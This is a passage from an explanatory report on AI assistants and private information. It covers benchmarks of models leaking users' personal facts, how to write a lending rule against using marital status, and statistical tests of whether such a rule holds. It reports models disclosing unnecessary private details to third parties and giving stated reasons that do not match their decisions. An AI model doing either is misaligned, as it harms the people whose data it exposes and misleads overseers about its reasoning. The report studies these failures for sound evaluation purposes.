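| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| *New labels* | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9.1% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 60.1% |

The chance that a model reveals a given fact at least once grows with the number of messages. If the chance is p in any one message, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n independent messages. With p at only 0.1%, five attempts at each of 40 tasks give an 18% chance. GPT-5's violations also rose, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. The 25.1% is cumulative, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of messages leak a given fact. The cumulative figure is more relevant to someone who uses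 an assistant every day.

Models often shared unnecessary details about the right subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Other violations were stranger, such as a message to a bank's loan officer that mentioned the applicant's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also gave GPT-5 more and less cautious instructions. Whenever violations fell, completeness fell too, and they concluded that the model was simply saying less. Newer models don't always face that trade-off. On Tamber and colleagues' test, a privacy instruction reduced leaks in all six commercial models. It lowered GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5% and slightly reduced how often the model left out something the task needed. Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its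 omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. Training may help more, at least in small models. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training kept a small Qwen model's violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model.

These CIMemories scores measure disclosure more than influence. The judge, another language model, counts a fact only if the message states its entire value explicitly. If an assistant recommended refusing a loan because of a divorce but didn't mention the divorce, the judge would record no violation.

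Other benchmarks come closer to measuring use. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to other people where those preferences don't belong. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures how often stored preferences make a model leave out information critical to a decision. Claude Haiku 5.5 left out a critical item in 4% of answers when the stored memory was neutral, and in 14% under the memory condition that affected it most, excluding deliberate injections. The same condition raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate from 16% to 64%. A reader who sees only the answer may not be able to tell that a preference shaped it.

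### What a rule has to settle

Two careful people could follow the instruction "Do not consider marital status" in quite different ways, partly because it doesn't specify which information it covers. It could cover only the entry on the form, or also a title, a former surname and a reference to "my late husband". A broad category such as "personal information" is worse, because the assistant has to decide what belongs in it.

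The rule must also specify whether it covers inferences and proxies. It could forbid the assistant from guessing whether someone is married but still let it consider their number of dependants, which is related to marriage but also affects what they can afford to repay. A lender that also wants to remove the indirect influence of marital status needs a stronger standard, such as the discrimination-free price or counterfactual fairness, and probably needs data on marital status to apply it.

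The rule should also specify which decisions it covers. Besides deciding on approval, an assistant may set an interest rate, ask for more documents or flag a file for review. The rule should cover intermediate outputs too. If the assistant writes a summary that mentions a divorce and a second model makes the decision from that summary, a rule that covers only the assistant's decisions does not stop the second model from using the divorce.

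A rule against using a fact must specify what to use in its place. Suppose a model gives an application a 70% chance of approval if the applicant is married, 50% if single and 55% if the form doesn't say. The lender could leave marital status blank and get 55%, average the married and single results equally and get 60%, or treat everyone as single and get 50%. The applicant's actual status has no effect under any of these rules, but the chance of approval differs. Leaving the status blank gives the decision the model would make without knowing it, but if nearly every other form states a marital status, the model may treat the blank as a sign that the applicant is hiding something. Removing the question from every form avoids this.

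A rule should state permitted uses as precisely as forbidden ones. "Use it only where necessary" leaves the assistant to decide what is necessary, whereas "use it to choose the title on letters" names a specific use. If a local law requires a spouse's signature on a mortgage, the rule should also list checking whether a spouse must sign as a permitted use.

Finally, the rule needs a procedure for cases where the assistant can't disregard the information. Courts can exclude the evidence or hold separate trials, and several judges in Wistrich and colleagues' study wanted to withdraw. A lender can send a redacted file to a fresh copy of the model or to a member of staff who hasn't seen the original. Without such a procedure, an assistant that detects the problem can only continue, and it may correct by the wrong amount.

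### Testing an existing instruction

Mireshghallah and colleagues' prompts are a useful test of this list because they include the template OpenAI used in September 2025 to present stored memories to its assistant. Under this template, memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The researchers then add a medium-strength privacy instruction to include only what is necessary for the purpose, and nothing "unnecessary or private".

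This instruction covers only what to include in a message. It leaves the model to judge what is private and what is necessary, and it doesn't address inferences or give a baseline. The strictest version adds a default of leaving a fact out when in doubt, but it has no procedure for a fact that the model can't set aside.

Under the template and the instruction together, the model is supposed to consider everything but mention only some of it. That may be suitable for drafting an email, but a lending assistant would be allowed to count a divorce against an applicant as long as it didn't say so in the letter.

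### A rule for a lending assistant

Here is one way to rewrite "Do not consider marital status" for an assistant that makes credit decisions and also writes to applicants:

> Marital status means whether the applicant is or has been single, married, in a civil partnership, separated, divorced or widowed. This rule also covers anything that reveals it, such as a title, a former surname or a mention of a spouse. Use marital status only to choose the name and title on letters to the applicant. The rest of the letter must not depend on it. Do not use marital status, or try to guess it, when deciding whether to lend, how much to lend, what interest to charge, which documents to request or whether to refer the file to staff. Leave it out of any summary or score that someone may use for those decisions. You may consider the applicant's own income, debts and number of dependants, but only to assess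 their ability to repay. Make each decision as you would if the form had never asked about marital status and nothing else in the file revealed it. If you cannot assess the file without relying on marital status, do not decide. Send the file to the review team, who will remove the information and assess it again.

In the notation of noninterference, the credit decision must be the same for every value of s, including "not stated", while the name and title on the letter may change. The fourth paragraph lets dependants count in the decision, so married and single applicants may still have different approval rates. Another lender might make a different choice about proxies.

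The last paragraph can itself lead the assistant to treat married and single applicants differently. Suppose some files give only a couple's combined income. The assistant can't tell how much the applicant earns, so it refers the file, and married applicants wait longer than single ones. Strictly, this breaks the third paragraph, which says that referrals must not depend on marital status. The lender could prevent most of these cases by asking every applicant for their own income from the start.

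Software can also enforce much of the rule better than an instruction to the model can. The lender can keep marital status and titles in a separate field, send the credit model a file without them, and give them only to a second model that writes the letter after the decision is final. The credit model would then need the instruction only for mentions that remain, such as a divorce in the applicant's explanation of a missed payment. The instruction's wording could still shift decisions about all applicants, as a warning shifted GPT-4.1's grades, so the lender should also test it on files that never mention marital status.

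## How to test whether a restriction on use holds

The lender's rule lets marital status affect only the name and title on a letter. To check whether the assistant follows the rule, a tester can compare its decisions on the same files with and without marital status. But the rule's wording and randomness in the model can also change decisions.

### Four versions of each file

The tester could start with several hundred past applications and make a blinded copy of each, leaving out the marital status, title, former surname and any mention of a spouse. Running both copies with and without the rule gives four decisions per file:

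| | No rule in the prompt | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded file | A | B |
| File with marital status | C | D |

A is the ordinary blinded decision, and D is the decision that applicants will get. Comparing D with B is fairer than comparing it with A, because B and D both include the rule and differ only in the information. A also differs from D in the prompt. If B and D match on every file, marital status isn't affecting the decisions.

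The difference between A and B is the effect of the rule's wording alone. If the rule makes the assistant refuse more people whatever their status, the increase will appear in this comparison, and the lender may want to reword the rule even though the assistant is obeying it. Comparing C with A shows whether there was any influence for the rule to remove.

Christian and Mazor seem to have run A, C and D but not B. Li and colleagues, by contrast, kept their date limit in both conditions they compared.

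All four versions must use the same files. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompts, applicants with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers compared comparable applications. The prompt and answer format should also match the ones the lender will use, since a good result in one format may not carry over to another.

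### Counting changed decisions

In a hypothetical test on 400 files, the tester runs version B twice, and the two runs disagree on 12 files, or 3%. Nothing changed between the runs, so these disagreements are noise. The tester then compares the first run with a run of version D, and they disagree on 36 files, or 9%. The excess over the noise is 6 percentage points, or about 24 applicants.

Of the 36 changes, 18 turned an approval into a refusal and 18 turned a refusal into an approval, so the approval rate is the same. If the changes also balance among married applicants and among single ones, the gap in approval rates between those groups is unchanged too. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no decisions, compares the two counts of 18 and detects no difference.

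To see whether chance could explain the excess, let b be the number of files that changed only when the tester added marital status, c the number that changed only in the rerun, and n the number of files. Then

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If no file changed in both comparisons, b is 36 and c is 12, so the standard error is 1.7 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 2.7 to 9.3 points. If all 12 files that changed in the rerun also changed when the tester added marital status, b is 24 and c is 0, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points. The excess is clearly above zero in both cases.

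Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, found the same pattern in a real test of server settings rather than instructions. A small Qwen model answered 3,380 questions before and after Rane switched the server to a less precise format for storing intermediate results. Compared with one reference run, 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. On average, the new format changed 3.4% of results, about twice as many as changed when the same questions were sent in a different order.

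Rane's results also show why two runs are too few to measure noise. Of three runs with identical settings, one pair disagreed on 25 questions and another on 62. When Rane used the pair that disagreed least to set the noise level, an automatic check wrongly failed the third run. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs, including some with the requests in a different order. The standard error above doesn't account for this problem, because its calculation assumes that the single rerun is typical.

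Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, doesn't remove the noise. Rane did this, but restarting the server still changed about a quarter of the texts and 1.4% of the graded results. A lender that runs its own model may be able to use slightly slower arithmetic whose results don't depend on which requests the server processes together. In Rane's test this made every rerun identical, so any difference in a decision had to come from the change being tested.

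Even without noise, the extra 6 points might not be due to marital status, because adding any sentence to a file can change a close decision. The tester should make another version that adds an irrelevant fact of similar length, such as the applicant's preferred day for phone calls. If this also changes 9% of decisions, there is no sign that marital status has more influence than an irrelevant fact.

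Close decisions are the easiest to change. In Rane's test, the tenth of questions on which the model was least sure contained 70% of the changes that harmless settings caused. But testing only borderline files could miss a lot. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how a user's objection changes a model's answer by comparing each conversation with a copy that lacked the objection. Across eleven models, the effect was several times larger when the model was nearly undecided between answers. In the cases where the effect was greatest, however, questions on which the model was certain still accounted for about half of the total.

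Noise hardly matters when the influence is large enough. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its unchanged prompts and found an average drift of 1.1 percentage points in medical triage, compared with a 15-point shift when the prompt was meant to influence the model.

### What a clean result can rule out

A tester can spot some failures without a comparison, for example when a summary mentions a divorce that the rule says to leave out. Suppose the tester reads 300 summaries and finds no such failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

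This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Rane's identical reruns showed no differences in 3,380 questions, which gives a limit of 0.09%. A lender with 50,000 applications a year could still have 500 failures at a rate of 1%. It would need about 3,000 summaries without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the assistant will handle. Three hundred files made from ten templates are closer to ten independent cases than to three hundred. Vohra and Ravikiran used 480 single applications in each of their three domains, but these came from only 12 basic profiles, which they list as a limitation.

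For changed decisions, the lender should decide in advance how much excess it can tolerate. Under Rane's check, a setup passes only if the upper limit on the excess is at most 0.5 points, and fails if the lower limit is above 0.5. Any other result is inconclusive. The invented assistant would fail. But even a perfectly obedient assistant could not be expected to pass with 400 files and 3% noise, because the upper limit would be about 2 points. It would need roughly 6,500 files to pass.

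The tester should also check that the test can detect a problem when there is one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage rankings and tried to recover them. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimate for one of 0.10 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A lender could similarly tell one copy of the assistant to count divorce against applicants, then see whether the test detects this.

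### Proxies in the blinded file

Comparing B with D can't detect the influence of a proxy, such as a joint savings account, because both files contain it.

The lender can test how much the blinded files reveal by having another model guess marital status from them. If 60% of applicants are married and the guesses are right 60% of the time, the files may reveal very little. If the guesses are right 85% of the time, the blinding has largely failed. This test shows only whether the information is available. To see whether the assistant uses it, the tester has to change the proxy, for example by replacing "joint savings account" with "savings account", and run the file again.

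This test works only if the edit leaves the applicant's ability to repay unchanged. For facts such as the number of dependants, the lender has to choose a standard for proxies before it can judge whether the model passed.

Blinding can also remove too much. In one example in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science, but answered with a made-up placeholder after the researchers replaced "Europe" with a code. In another, anonymising a medical question happened to turn a wrong answer into a right one. A tester who finds a large difference between B and D should therefore read some of the blinded files before attributing it to the assistant.

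### When the knowledge is in the weights

Suppose an applicant is a well-known actor whose divorce was in the news. The model may remember it, and leaving the field blank won't help. The lender can put the same finances under an invented name, but someone testing forecasts of real events needs another substitute for the blinded decision:

| Substitute | What makes it useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
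| Events after the training cutoff | The same model, truly ignorant of the outcome | The questions are different and may be harder |
| An earlier model from the same family | The same questions, without the later knowledge | The earlier model may be less capable |
| A false date or disguised case | The same model and the same figures | The model may recognise the case, or react to the disguise |
| A model retrained without the facts | Closest to never having learned them | Expensive, and it may infer the facts anyway |

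Li and colleagues recommend the first approach, which is probably the best choice when there are enough recent events. Yan and colleagues and He and colleagues built families of models for the second. Models are now available with a wide range of cutoffs, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text ends before the First World War. Eliseev and Seleznev's use of false dates is an example of the third approach.

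Two models retrained from scratch can differ from each other, just as two runs of the same model can. To allow for this, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one category of picture and compared them with classifiers that had learned the category and then gone through unlearning. After unlearning with a method called SCRUB, a classifier recognised none of the forgotten pictures and 99% of the others, as a retrained one did. But its activations for the forgotten pictures matched those of the retrained models less closely than before unlearning, scoring 0.52 instead of 0.58 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A retrained model compared with other retrained models scored 0.80.

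Yong and colleagues conclude that looking only at outputs overstates how much a model has forgotten. Odd activations don't by themselves violate a rule about decisions, but they matter more if later training can easily bring the knowledge back, a risk the researchers also found.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model retains a fact. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without a set of facts still answered a considerable share of questions about them correctly, probably because similar facts remained in its training data.

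### Separating a medical abstract from its identifier

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tested whether models judge a medical trial from the text they are given or from what they already know about it. Three models had to say whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal, and 58% of the trials had.

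Windisch first removed content step by step until only the article's DOI was left. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies an article and contains almost no information about its findings. He then rewrote each abstract to report the opposite result and showed the rewritten abstracts with and without the real DOI. In these two conditions, accuracy in the table means agreement with the rewritten result.

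| What the model read | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed result | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed result and real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models overwhelmingly followed the text, even when it contradicted the real result. Their accuracy from titles is harder to interpret, because some titles report the result and others may have triggered recall of a famous trial.

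The DOI alone gave the three models some information about whether a trial succeeded. Their overall accuracy is only a little above the 58% that a model would get by always answering "positive". But when accuracy on successful trials and accuracy on failed trials are averaged, the models scored 63% to 66%, while always answering "positive" would score 50%, because it gets every successful trial right and every failed one wrong. The models may have remembered particular trials, or they may have used the journal and year that a DOI can reveal, since some journals probably publish more positive results than others.

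Windisch interprets the small drops in the last row as a sign that the DOI sometimes competes with the text, but this is weaker evidence. If the DOI had led Gemini to recall the real results, its accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of rewritten abstract. With the DOI, Gemini's accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on trials rewritten as successes but rose from 99% to 100% on those rewritten as failures, which looks more like a general shift towards answering "negative". Claude got worse on both kinds, but only by about two trials each. The models ran at their default settings without a fixed random seed, so this could be noise.

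One of the controls that Windisch proposes is to use another trial's DOI. If this causes the same drop, the model is reacting to the presence of a DOI rather than remembering the trial. Made-up DOIs with the same publisher and year could separate memory of the trial from knowledge of the journal.

A lender can adapt both parts of this method. It can remove items from a file one at a time and have a model guess marital status after each removal, to find which items reveal it. It can also test a file that gives the status as "single" but keeps the title "Mrs", to see which of the two a decision follows.

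### Checking that permitted uses survive

An assistant that refused everyone, or sent every file to the review team, would make the same decisions in B and D. The tester should therefore count referrals as a separate outcome and check that the assistant still responds to the facts it may use. One way is to raise the income in a sample of files and see whether approvals rise about as much with the rule as without it. The number of dependants needs a similar check, because an assistant that associates children with marriage may start ignoring both.

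Letters need their own test because marital status should change only the title. The tester can request the same letter for a "Mrs" and a "Ms", check that each title is right, and compare everything after the greeting. If the assistant gets more titles wrong with the rule than without it, the rule is probably stopping a use the lender wanted to allow.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Changes in decisions are the strongest evidence of whether a rule about use holds, because the rule restricts decisions. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model approved 27.1% of the Black applicants and 27.3% of the White applicants. The researchers conclude that it doesn't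 use race in these decisions, but in 22 pairs it approved only one of the two applicants, 12 times the White one and 10 times the Black one. The result rules out a large average preference, but it doesn't rule out an effect on individual applicants. Comparing this number with how often decisions change between two names from the same group would show whether race had anything to do with those 22 pairs.

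An assistant's text can prove that it mentioned something it shouldn't have, but the text is weak evidence of whether the assistant used that information. Even avoiding a subject can reveal it, as the experiments with secret numbers showed.

Stated reasons are useful leads, but they may not be accurate. If an assistant writes that it refused someone because of a divorce, the lender should investigate. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested choices about a hospital by making two options equal on one attribute at a time. Depending on the attribute, this changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 9% to 24% of cases and its stated reason in 17% to 43%, so the reasons were less stable than the choices. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave each fact in credit decisions. An attribute combining personal status and sex received about 8% of the total weight, and the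 models' stated reasoning about protected attributes didn't match their decisions.

Even when a model's reasoning shows no trace of the forbidden fact, the fact may still have influenced its answer, as Li and colleagues' forecasts showed. Their automatic check probably missed few references to later events, since it agreed with human readers on 94% of a small sample.

Asking the model directly can be misleading too. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "fairness test" as one of several possible purposes for their disguised requests, the models chose it 70% of the time, but they chose it 74% of the time for requests that contained no comparison between groups.

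Probes of activations can show that information is present, but not that the model used it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained a model on text with anonymised names. This cut its score from 34.1 to 2.9 on questions it had to answer from memory. A probe could still identify the person or thing in question from the model's activations 52% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary model.

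Changing the activations is more informative, but the type of change matters. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference between activations for Black-associated and White-associated names, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to applications with White-associated names. In some middle layers, the largest multiplier turned nearly all of 32 approvals into refusals. Adding differences between names from the same group had much less effect, but those differences were also much smaller, so the same multiplier would have changed the activations less.

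This shows that a strong enough signal can change the decisions, but not that it does so at its normal strength. Removing the information from the activations, as in the hiring experiments, tests ordinary use more closely. A lender that finds a strong hidden signal but no excess in changed decisions has no evidence that the assistant is breaking the rule today. It still has good reason to repeat the four-version test whenever the prompt or the model changes.
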